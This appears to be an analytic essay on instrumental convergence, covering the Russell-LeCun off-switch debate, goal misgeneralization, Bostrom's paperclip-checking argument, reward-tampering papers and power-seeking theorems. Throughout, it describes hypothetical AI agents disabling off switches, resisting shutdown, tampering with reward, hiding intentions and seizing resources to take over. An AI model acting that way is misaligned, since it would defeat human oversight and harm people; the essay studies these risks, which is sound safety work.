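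Stuart Russell illustrated that point with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that collects rewards by choosing one action after another. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off before it gets there, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the person intervenes with probability *p*, and the button always works and carries no penalty for pressing it. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button even if *p* is tiny, without needing a survival instinct or any hatred of people.

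LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to put open-ended objectives into a super-intelligent machine "without some safeguard terms", and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way to add more later. If these measures failed, people could attack the machine physically or send a specialised machine against it. He compared worrying about a machine without safeguards to worrying about cars without brakes.

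In the toy problem, a safeguard term would be a penalty *h* for switching off the person. Pressing the button would then be worth 1 − *h*, so the robot would leave the person alone whenever *h* is greater than *p*. LeCun is right that this is easy to write down, but the robot may have other options. Zador, who thought that killing people was an unlikely solution, suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. The penalty does not cover force fields, so this plan would again be worth 1. Russell pointed out that researchers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Richard Mallah, who also took part, thought there were too many such caveats to add each one to an objective, and that people would have strong economic reasons to sell AI before they had got it right. A commenter on Loosemore's essay, a related critique, wrote that designers could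 probably guard against any particular disaster, but not against all of them by thinking up examples.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later assessment, often agrees with Russell and his fellow AI researcher Yoshua Bengio but complains that "confusion hangs thick in the air". Some of the confusion arose because Russell was describing the best action in a problem he had defined, while Zador was asking how often such an action would be best in the real world.

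Russell and LeCun got further when they discussed a real case. Russell said that developers give machines the wrong objective all the time, such as maximizing clicks when selecting social media posts. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. LeCun saw it as ordinary engineering, in which people make mistakes and then fix them.

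The episode supports both sides. Capable designers do choose bad objectives, which undermines the claim that only fools would, but they can also replace an objective if nothing stops them. Facebook's software did not plan to protect its objective, but the machine in the thought experiments would have a reason to protect its own. LeCun came close to identifying this as the main disagreement. He suggested that both sides could agree that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective and that people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective nobody could modify.

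Bengio added that mistakes do only limited, local harm while the agents are weak. More capable agents can more easily exploit any gap between what people asked for and what they wanted, and do more damage in the process, which leaves less time to react. He suspected that a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

### Would the machine notice the mistake?

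In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) discusses an AI that sets out to maximize human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, whatever they say about it. He argues that the AI could behave this way only under what he calls the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*, by which it acts on its conclusions even when there is good evidence that its reasoning went wrong. In his view, an intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have unclear edges, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has had to cut some of its reasoning short. It should therefore suspect a mistake when its programmers object to the drip.

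Loosemore predicts that such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many weak constraints together, as he thinks human minds do. In the 2014 paper, he concludes that even the worst design of this type would never become the nanny. In another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that the redesigned system is "(probably)" safer.

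His argument works for a machine that aims at happiness in the ordinary sense but has a bad theory of what happiness is. The programmers' protest would then be evidence against the theory. But if the machine's goal is simply a high level of dopamine in human brains, it could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still find nothing to correct, because it learns nothing new about dopamine from the protest.

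Loosemore has a better case against one of Yudkowsky's examples. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has the goal of maximizing its programmers' satisfaction with its code and rewires their brains so that they approve. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. A firm rule that the machine must ask first would block the plan, which works only if approval is a quantity to maximize. Designers can therefore prevent this failure if they specify the check correctly.

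The philosopher Steve Petersen reaches a hopeful conclusion by a different route in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He starts by observing that "maximize paperclips" is far too vague to program. It does not specify whether staples count, or whether paperclips still count if they are 20 nanometres long, so flimsy that they would snap in use, or in a world with no paper left to clip. Programmers could not answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to work out its final goal for itself.

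This seems impossible at first, because to learn something an agent needs a standard for getting it right, and then that standard looks like its real final goal. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, meaning that the machine adjusts its goals and its beliefs until they fit together. He finds an example in a design discussed by Bostrom, in which a machine considers many candidate utility functions and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one. The value of a possible world *w* is then

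V(w) = Σ P(U | w) × U(w)

where the sum runs over the candidate functions *U*, and P(U | w) is the probability that *U* is the right function in that world. Programmers would still have to say what makes a function "right", and Petersen admits that nobody knows how to do this in detail.

Petersen next argues that a machine that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its own future and that of a successor with the same goals. It should likewise see no sharp line between itself and its predecessors, including its human designers. It would therefore take an interest in why they wanted paperclips, and make useful ones. If the designer was a mad scientist who wanted everything and everyone made into paperclips, the machine would see that her aims also grew out of other people's. It would end up trying to reconcile the goals of humanity in general, which Petersen thinks may simply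 be ethical reasoning.

Looking backwards is the weakest part of the argument. A woman who hopes that her children will finish her work may feel no obligation to finish her grandparents'. A machine could also decide whether staples count as paperclips in a coherent way that ignored what its designers wanted. Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If someone could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, and a machine could become superintelligent while maximizing the number of such paperclips, "we would still be in serious trouble".

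### Understanding is not caring

Defenders of the scenarios usually answer these critics by distinguishing between knowing what people want and being motivated to provide it. Rob Bensinger gives the standard version in his LessWrong essay *The genie knows but doesn’t care*. He argues that a superintelligent machine would know what its programmers meant, perhaps better than they did, but that this knowledge would affect its behaviour only if its goals gave the knowledge some importance.

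Readers debated this at length in the comments on the essay. One asked how a machine could ever become powerful if it didn't care about avoiding mistakes like autocorrect's embarrassing word changes. The reply was that these are mistakes only because the person typing intended something else. A machine whose final goal was to produce whatever today's autocorrect would produce would have no reason to improve the results. Another contributor described a program meant to hit a tennis ball that always moves the racket out of the way because somebody inserted an instruction wrongly. A better grasp of physics would not help the program play tennis, because it already calculates the ball's path perfectly.

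A critic quoted in the thread makes a harder objection. To work at all, the machine must care about having accurate beliefs and making good plans, so why should it be any more difficult to make it care about what humans mean? The reply is that the difficulty is in making a machine care about the right thing, since making it care about something is easy. False beliefs also get in the way of almost any goal, so a machine has its own reasons to correct them, whereas being friendly to people, Bensinger writes, helps with "barely any goals". A machine does have a reason to please people, but only while they can still switch it off.

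Bensinger also sees a problem of timing, because an AI that is still weak enough to be safe may be too limited to tell its designers how to specify a good goal, while one clever enough to tell them is dangerous if it already has the wrong goal. He accepts that code that made an AI care about its programmers' true intentions would solve the problem. Some readers thought such code might be much easier to write than the intentions, or that it might be enough for the AI to care approximately about those intentions. Carlsmith makes a related case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He wants AI systems that follow instructions safely, and he thinks their motives could be rather strange as long as they were reliably motivated to reject any option that meant going rogue.

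Bensinger's distinction refutes the claim that intelligence alone would protect us from a bad goal. But it doesn't show that a system that understands people will fail to do what they mean. Whether that happens depends on how developers build the system.

### A cancer cure and a question to GPT-4o

Thorstad quotes a well-known example from Russell's 2019 book, in which a worthy goal has something missing. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours it has read the medical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because testing the compounds on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure.

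Cancer kills about 25,000 people a day, or one every 3.5 seconds, which is a good reason to hurry. But the goal as worded specifies only a cure and a date, not the lives that made the date important. A machine designed to prevent as many cancer deaths as possible would at least have to count the deaths that might result from tumours it induced.

Thorstad replies that such examples assume people must write a machine's goal as a bare formula. Language models do not receive goals this way, and they have a good understanding of morality and of what people mean by their instructions. To illustrate, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it answered no and explained that its goal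 would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

Thorstad's evidence was one informal query to GPT-4o, a model he described as far from the best and that newer models have superseded. The answer shows that GPT-4o could identify what was wrong with the plan when someone described it. In Russell's story, though, the machine comes up with the plan itself while working on a problem it has the power to solve. A system that understood human values but didn't care about them could also have given Thorstad the same answer.

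More broadly, he is right that designers no longer have to list every caveat in advance if a system learns from an enormous amount of human writing what people usually want. That makes it much less plausible that one careless sentence would cause a catastrophe. But designers may still misspecify what they reward during training. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head.

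### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward. In this failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, the learned goal produces good results in training but bad ones in a new situation. It corresponds to the inner failure that, according to LessWrong, Yudkowsky meant the paperclip story to illustrate.

Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. The agent came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Consider a hypothetical maze with two keys and ten chests, where each key opens one chest and then disappears. Both keys are useful, so an agent that values keys and an agent that values chests will each pick up every key they find, and may score about the same.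 In a maze with ten keys and two chests, eight of the keys are useless, but the agent that values keys will still collect them. The designers rewarded the right thing, but they couldn't tell from the training mazes which goal the agent had learned.

Thorstad also describes an agent that was trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible, and then caused deforestation elsewhere. But he doubts that such cases tell us much about advanced AI. He expects systems to misgeneralize less as they become more capable and train in a wider range of environments, and he says that no known example comes close to the degree of failure a catastrophe would require. He adds that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. This last point is again about understanding, whereas the key-collector's problem was what it valued. Broader training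 is a better reason for optimism, though it helps only if it includes situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour.

Misgeneralization weakens the claim that competent designers would avoid these failures, because an agent can learn an unintended goal even from a well-chosen reward.

### Two separate faults

LeCun's remark about open-ended objectives without safeguard terms conflates two faults, since a goal can be open-ended, misspecified, both or neither. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI with the safest combination. It carries out limited tasks that it can complete with bounded effort and resources, and it can ask its user questions before and during the work. In the table, "correctly specified" means the goal matches what the person giving it wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else.

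| | Limited goal | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctly specified** | One translation, within a set budget, with questions to the user when the text is ambiguous | Petersen's mad scientist, who really does want everything and everyone made into paperclips |
| **Misspecified** | Russell's cancer cure, as quickly as possible and with no mention of the patients | As many smiles as possible, from designers who wanted people to be happy |

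The cancer example does not fit its cell perfectly. The search for a cure can end, but "as quickly as possible" always favours a faster method, which makes the mass experiment attractive. Without those words, the machine might run ordinary trials, although its goal would still not rule out the mass experiment.

A goal can be both badly defined and unbounded, and fixing one fault can leave the other in place. In a passage Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky supposes that the smile machine's programmers manage to exclude all the tiny artificial faces and dolls. The machine would then fill the galaxy with as many real "smiling human faces" as the available matter allowed. If the programmers instead kept the original definition of a smile but asked for only a million, the machine might still make a million worthless faces, but it would then have no further use for the galaxy.

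A simple calculation separates the effect of omitting a harm from a goal from the effect of leaving the goal unbounded. In this example, machines can take steel from people who need it, and the people lose 2 units for each tonne taken. A machine with a limited goal gains 1 unit per tonne for the first 100 tonnes and nothing after that, while a machine with an open-ended goal gains 1 unit from every tonne. If their goals include the people's full loss, neither machine takes any steel. If the goals omit it, the first takes 100 tonnes and the second takes all the steel it can reach. Counting the loss at only half a unit per tonne gives the same result as omitting it, because the gain of 1 unit is still larger.

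In this example the omission causes the harm, and the open-ended goal determines how far the harm extends. A machine with an open-ended goal that gave every loss its proper weight would stop when taking more did more harm than good, so LeCun is right that safeguard terms could in principle make even an open-ended objective safe. But those terms would have to cover everything the machine might damage, and that list grows as the machine can do more. With a limited goal, a missing item may matter less, because the machine may finish before it does anything the designers forgot to rule out.

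Russell's example shows why "may" is necessary. The machine needs only one cure, but it harms everyone alive because the fastest method happens to involve them all. The size of the disaster depends on the means available as well as on whether the goal has an end. A correct specification also protects only the person whose wishes it captures, so the mad scientist's machine could harm others while doing exactly as she asked.

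The arithmetic in the steel example also assumes that the limited machine is completely certain when it has 100 tonnes. It stops there because of this certainty, which real machines lack.

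## The case that limited goals can lead to the same outcome

A machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips can finish its task without being certain that it has finished. It may have miscounted, its camera may be faulty, or one paperclip may be slightly too short. Defenders of the scenarios base much of their argument about limited goals on this uncertainty. If the machine maximizes its chance of success, and extra resources would increase that chance slightly, it has a reason to acquire them even though it has no use for another paperclip.

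### Thirty-two paperclips, and then the checks

A footnote in Bostrom's 2012 paper describes an agent that maximizes expected utility and has the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use some extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and to correct any mistakes. It could then run a second batch of tests, and a third. Each batch adds much less expected utility than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Such an agent, Bostrom writes, "could pursue unlimited resource acquisition if there were no relevant cost" to it in doing so.

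In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers designers who ask an AI for a million paperclips instead of as many as possible. He argues that a reasonable AI never gives exactly zero probability to having failed, so carrying on, perhaps by "counting and recounting the paperclips", has a higher expected utility than halting. He calls the result "malignant infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains this as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure at our expense, and reduces the order to ten paperclips. The size of the order makes no difference because the argument depends on the AI's doubt that it has filled it. Bostrom makes exceptions for an AI with a special kind of motivation system, and for one whose goal penalizes plans with very wide effects on the world.

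If the goal is at least 32 good paperclips, a machine that has completed the order can use resources to make spares as well as to count. Suppose each paperclip has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault. The chance that the first 32 are all sound is about 72 per cent. With one spare, the chance of having at least 32 sound ones rises to about 96 per cent, and with two it is over 99 per cent. Each further spare raises the chance slightly, so a maximizer has a reason to add a third and a fourth, although sound paperclips beyond 32 add nothing to its utility. If the order were for exactly 32, the machine would lose this reason to make spares but would still have a reason to keep counting.

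A check is useful only if the machine can act on the result. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper that information an agent will never use in a decision has no value to it, unless it values knowledge for its own sake. If the order is for 32 paperclips in a box at noon on Friday, a recount at one o'clock cannot change whether the machine succeeded. The argument therefore applies only while the machine can still correct a mistake, which for a goal with a fixed deadline means before the deadline.

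### What each check adds

Some made-up numbers show how this process could continue for ever and how it could stop. Suppose the machine starts with a 1 per cent chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes 90 per cent of the chance that remains. Its utility is 1 if there are 32 good paperclips and 0 if there are not, so its expected utility is simply its chance of success. Check number *k* adds

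gain(k) = 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1^(k − 1)

The last column of the table subtracts a cost of 0.000001 per check, on the same scale as the utility.

| Check | Chance of error before | Chance of error after | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008999 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.000899 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.000089 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.000008 |
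| 5 | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 | −0.0000001 |

If checks carry no penalty, the agent never stops checking. All the checks after the fourth could together add at most 0.000001, but stopping would add nothing, so a maximizer continues. With a penalty of 0.000001 per check, the agent stops after four, because the fifth would add less than the penalty.

If every check used the same amount of resources, even a very small penalty for using them would soon end the checking, because dividing the penalty by a thousand adds only three more checks. But a sensible machine would run the easy tests first, and removing the last traces of doubt might take far more equipment. Suppose the first check uses one tonne of steel, each later check uses ten times as much as the one before, and the machine counts every tonne as a loss of 10⁻²⁰. It stops after nine checks, having used about 111 million tonnes.

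Bostrom's reasonable AI is an ideal reasoner, but a real machine could fall short of that ideal by accident. If it stored its chance of success as an ordinary double-precision number, which holds about sixteen digits, the number would round to exactly 1 after fifteen checks, and the next check would appear to add nothing. A machine that stored its chance of failure instead would keep checking, so this quirk of programming is a poor safeguard.

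### The broom and the cauldron

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017) makes the argument with a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Yudkowsky had already used the cauldron example in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which MIRI published as *AI Alignment*.

In MIRI's transcript of the Google talk, Mickey writes a program for the broom that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program estimates the expected score of as many actions as it has time to consider, and picks one with a high expected score. The broom gets no points per bucket, so it has no obvious incentive to overfill the cauldron. But if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability. There might be a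 leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so it keeps fetching water.

Soares concludes that maximizing expected utility makes the broom's goal open-ended. More exactly, it makes the broom's effort open-ended. The goal stays limited, because a second full cauldron would still be worth nothing to the broom. Given a galaxy, the paperclip maximizer would fill it with paperclips and the broom would fill it with pumps, sensors and walls around one cauldron, but the outcome would be much the same for anyone living there.

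Soares partly blames what Mickey's score leaves out. He lists some terms a person would include: minus 10 if the workshop floods, plus 0.2 if the result is funny, and minus a million if somebody gets killed. Suppose one more bucket would raise the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.95 per cent, a gain of 0.0005. The broom would fetch it under Mickey's score, but with the flooding penalty included, it would not if the trip had more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a flood, since 10 × 0.00005 = 0.0005.

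Adding a value can also create more work for a maximizer. If a death counts as minus a million, the broom has a reason to keep reducing the chance that anyone dies, and that chance never reaches zero either. Soares makes a similar point about Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not let a human come to harm through inaction. He argues that a system that followed this law strictly would be massively disruptive, because it would have to intervene to prevent even the smallest risks of the slightest harms. He adds that even if a system's overall task is limited, some of its parts may not be. For example, a subprocess might be maximizing something about how the system uses memory.

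Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes an agent whose only goal is to keep a button pressed for as long as possible. The agent would build fortresses to protect the button, and store energy to maintain the fortresses and repair the button. If one plan keeps the button pressed with a probability of 0.999, another might raise that to 0.9999 by using the mass and energy of one more star. The goal is limited in one respect, since a button cannot be more than pressed, but "as long as possible" is open-ended in time. According to the entry, an agent would use every joule of energy it could get if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule.

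To meet this condition, an argument must show that acquiring extra resources is better than the machine's other options, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital compares a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco with a $400 one. If you need to be there, either is better than staying at home, but that is no reason to choose the $20,000 ticket. Similarly, seizing a steel mill to check 32 paperclips might be better than doing nothing, but the machine will not do it if a better microscope would give it just as much certainty.

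### The coffee robot after delivery

Stuart Russell's coffee robot illustrates a separate argument, about survival. Russell had already described the robot's incentive to disable its off switch in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American three years before his debate with LeCun. In Soares's gentler version, a robot going to buy milk picks the safer of two routes because that makes it more likely to return with the milk.

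An interest in survival does not by itself lead to resource capture. A robot on a five-minute errand has little use for a power station, and LeCun replied in the debate that its interest in survival would end once it delivered the coffee. But he assumes that the robot knows it has succeeded. If it maximizes the probability of having delivered the right coffee to the right person, and could still correct a mistake, it has a reason to stay switched on after the delivery.

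Designers might try to include shutdown in the goal. Soares considers a broom that scores 1 if the cauldron is full while its suspend button is off, and also scores 1 if it has suspended itself while the button is on. Each half of this goal is limited, but the broom now has a strong incentive to influence whether anyone presses the button. If suspending itself is easier than filling the cauldron, it will try to get somebody to press the button.

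Russell proposes a robot that is unsure what people value. In his model, outlined in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), the robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. For example, suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, and the human allows the plan only when it is good, the expected value is 5, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

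This result depends on the human judging the plan well and on the robot remaining unsure. It also complicates the claim that uncertainty makes a machine more dangerous. A machine that is unsure whether it has reached a known goal has a reason to keep checking, but one that is unsure what its goal should be can have a reason to let people stop it.

### Guarding a small territory

A superintelligence that cares only about its home planet would use distant matter for computing and defence. Bostrom accepts that both uses might bring "steeply declining returns", but thinks expansion could still continue indefinitely because acquiring more resources would take less and less effort.

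Whether the agent keeps acquiring matter depends on how quickly the gain from each shipment shrinks compared with the loss from obtaining it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first shipment adds 0.01 to the agent's expected utility and obtaining it subtracts 0.001. If both figures halve with each later shipment, every shipment is worth obtaining, however small the gain becomes. If the gain halves but the loss falls by only 10 per cent each time, the agent stops after the fourth shipment. Bostrom expects something closer to the first case, because an agent that has built and launched one self-copying probe can leave the probe's descendants to do the rest.

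The example works better against proposals to restrict where a goal applies than against proposals to restrict how much it requires, since a goal can be narrow in scope and still open-ended. The argument extends to a limited goal if the agent has to keep what it produces. A machine that must ensure that 32 paperclips remain in a drawer could always make them safer by building another wall, whereas a machine that only had to make them once has no reason to protect them afterward.

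### Capped reward

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, which extends the argument to reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter explain it for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera shows this number to an agent, which chooses actions to maximize it.

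The number on the box and the number the camera records have always matched, so the agent cannot tell from experience which one determines its reward. If it can find out without risking much reward, a rational agent will run a test, perhaps by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The test shows that its reward matches what the camera records. From then on, the agent tries to make the camera record a 1, whatever is happening to the world.

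No reward can exceed 1, but the agent can always reduce the risk of losing it. Asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" could all damage the camera, and extra energy would help guard against each. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth, which it would want for a fortress around its camera. They assume that the agent has no strong built-in belief about where its reward comes from, that an agent could gain that much power, and that it would beat humans in a direct contest. They call these assumptions plausible but ask researchers to look for designs that would violate them.

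The agent's goal is less limited than the cap suggests, because the camera must see a 1 "forevermore" and the cap applies to each day's reward but not to the total. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that something destroys the camera, the agent can expect 100 days of full reward. Reducing the daily risk to 0.1 per cent raises this to 1,000 days, and reducing it to 0.01 per cent raises it to 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in risk adds more than the last, whereas each paperclip check added less than the one before.

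If each day's reward counts 1 per cent less than the previous day's, the total cannot exceed 100. The same three levels of risk then give totals of about 50, 91 and 99, so more protection still helps the agent, but by less each time. Only this discounted version closely resembles the 32 paperclips. The argument for capped reward is therefore strongest when the agent cares about an unlimited future, and a critic could fairly count that as an open-ended goal.

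*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an agent that could overwrite the place in memory that holds its reward. People who discovered the tampering would probably shut the agent down, so it would have a reason to preserve itself, hide its intentions and gather enough power to take over before tampering. Here too, the agent aims to secure maximal reward "until the end of time".

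*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found that capping an agent's total reward does not stop it from tampering. Its artificial agents were rewarded for reducing their own internal needs. The rewards in an episode add up to the need at the start minus the need at the end, so an agent that starts with a need of 10 can earn no more than 10. Other researchers had proposed rewards of this kind as a safer target because they weaken the incentive for extreme actions. Yet across several tasks, the agents used an action that reset their needs directly. This is evidence that an agent can earn a bounded reward without serving the reward's purpose, but it does not show that the agent would go on to build a fortress to protect the reward.

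### Conditions for the argument

The checking argument works only if the system is a maximizer. A satisficer with a threshold of 99 per cent could accept the original 32 paperclips without running any checks. Soares says that when people set a task, they want the system to "not try too hard" even if it has plenty of resources left. Turning that into a precise instruction is harder than it sounds, and researchers have proposed several designs for it.

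The machine's doubt must also last, and more resources must be able to reduce it. If all its cameras share the same fault, another photograph will not help. Some doubts may be impossible to reduce with any instrument. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a superintelligence might take seriously the possibility that it lives in a computer simulation, which could give it quite different reasons for action. But a maximizer with free resources would give up on a doubt only if it were certain that nothing could reduce it, and that certainty would be no more justified than certainty about its paperclips.

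The agent must also give up almost nothing to acquire resources, which is why Bostrom makes exceptions for agents whose technology demands a lot of resources or who face strong rivals. Even an agent with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, expects the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits, fears that the technology would threaten its own stability, or has made a binding commitment not to develop it.

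Finally, the argument requires that the machine give up nothing else it values by continuing. People who have locked the front door could check it again, but most stop after a time or two because they have other things to do. The machine that has made its 32 paperclips has no other use for its time or steel, so it has no such reason to stop checking.

According to Arbital, agents will seek more resources unless engineers deliberately prevent it. The entry grants that an agent with a penalty for its impact on the world, and goals it can satisfy in a bounded region with bounded effort, would probably take only the minimum it needed. But most utility functions one could write in a simple programming language would lack at least one of these features. This is a claim about a range of possible programs, and developers do not choose from that range at random. The entry acknowledges this limit,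 warning that instrumental convergence is not a prediction about what any particular laboratory will build.

### Costs to the machine and costs to others

A critic can reasonably object that every check uses electricity, wears out equipment and takes time. In the calculation above, a penalty of one millionth was enough to stop the machine after four checks. If the resources used by real checks have the same effect, the machine won't keep checking forever.

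Defenders reply that a cost affects the machine's choice only if it affects something the machine values. The factory's owner pays the electricity bill, and the neighbours lose their steel. Neither loss lowers the score of a machine that gets 1 for having 32 paperclips and 0 for not having them, so the figure to subtract in the table is still zero. Bostrom's condition allows for this by specifying that there must be no relevant cost "to the agent".

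The reply is correct about the electricity bill, but the machine's utility function needs no separate term for risks to the paperclips. Seizing a steel mill for another check might provoke the owners into destroying the paperclips for good. After four checks, the chance of error is one in a million, and a fifth would lower it by 0.0000009. If seizing the mill carries a one-in-a-million chance of that retaliation, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, and the machine should leave the mill alone.

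How long such restraint lasts depends on how strong the machine is. While people can still damage what it values, it has a reason not to provoke them, but also a reason to hide its activities or protect itself from them. Once it is safe from them, it can take the mill without risk. Bostrom's examples of unlimited expansion concern a machine that has already reached this point, because a singleton has no serious opponents.

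A penalty for using resources, written into the machine's own goal, would still apply at that stage, and it would restrain a limited goal far more reliably than an open-ended one. A machine with a limited goal and a 1 per cent chance of error can gain at most 0.01 units from checking. If it counts each tonne of steel used as a loss of 0.000001 units, it will never use more than 10,000 tonnes on checks. By contrast, if a machine gains a billionth of a unit for every paperclip, without limit, a tonne of steel is worth about 0.001 units to it, because a tonne makes about a million paperclips. That is a thousand times the penalty, so the machine will keep making paperclips until it runs out of steel.

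Like LeCun's safeguard terms, the penalty could have gaps. It might not count the steel used by other machines that this one builds. Soares describes a similar loophole in his suspend button, where the broom could suspend itself, as the goal required, but leave another agent to keep filling the cauldron.

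## What the power-seeking theorems assume and prove

The arguments about 32 paperclips and a full cauldron each concern a single goal, and a critic can reply that somebody picked that goal to make the point. Several researchers have tried to prove more generally that agents with most possible goals would seek power. Their work also helps test the claim that the danger depends on unbounded utility, because a theorem's assumptions are explicit. The set-up of the best-known theorems rules out an unbounded utility function.

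### Rewards in a finite world

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to clarify the dispute between people who expect advanced AI to seek power and people, such as LeCun and Zador, who think this fear projects human instincts onto machines. They use a Markov decision process, as Russell did for his coffee robot, with a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent collects that number at each step it spends there. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

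total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A finite list of rewards has a largest member, so when γ is below 1 the total discounted reward has a ceiling, as it does for the agent guarding its camera. When γ is 1 the sum could grow without limit, so Turner and colleagues compare average reward per step, which cannot exceed the largest reward. Every agent in the model therefore has a bounded utility function. Each is also a maximizer, because the theorems concern optimal policies, which are rules for choosing actions that earn the highest score available.

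They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they work out the best total an agent could earn from there under one reward function, then average this over many reward functions. They subtract the reward of the present state, since the agent can no longer affect it, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

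Here R is a reward function, R(s) is the reward it gives to state s, and V*(s) is the highest total reward available from s under R. The definition requires all the rewards in the average to lie within fixed limits, because otherwise the average might not exist.

Suppose each state's reward is independent of the others and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state, whose reward averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With *k* states to choose from, the average is k/(k + 1).

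Suppose an agent cares only about the state it ends in and can choose between shutdown and *k* other end states. Under the same assumptions, each of the *k* + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent prefers shutdown with probability 1/(*k* + 1). That is 25 per cent if *k* is 3 and 1 per cent if *k* is 99. The agent usually avoids shutdown because its favourite end state is more likely to be one of the others, not because it dislikes being switched off.

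### What "most" goals means

The theorems do not require goals to come from independent draws between 0 and 1, an assumption few people would accept for real goals. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle it, so that the same numbers go to different states. They then count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action if at least as many versions favour it over the alternative as favour the alternative over it.

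The main results depend on comparing sets of options. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each choice closes off the other side. The right contains a copy of the left if the states can be relabelled so that everything available on the left matches something available on the right. In that case, going right gives at least as much power for most reward functions, and is also optimal for most. If the right also has useful options beyond that copy, the same does not hold for going left. Under a further result, agents concerned with long-run average reward tend not to stay forever in any particular state. Since an agent can never leave a shutdown state, such agents tend to avoid entering one. In Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though the great majority have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

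The optimal action still does not always lead to more power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one position has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but moving to the more powerful position is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it would be a detour for most reward functions. They also admit that their measure can credit an agent with power it could never use. For example, some sequence of choices would lead any reader to buy a winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore suggest a version that counts only the best policy the agent knows about.

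The framework covers limited goals. For example, an agent might want only one of the same four end states, shutdown and three others, and score it 1 and the rest 0. There are four ways to assign the 1, and only one gives it to shutdown, so the agent avoids shutdown in three cases out of four. The agent can complete its goal, but this doesn't change the count.

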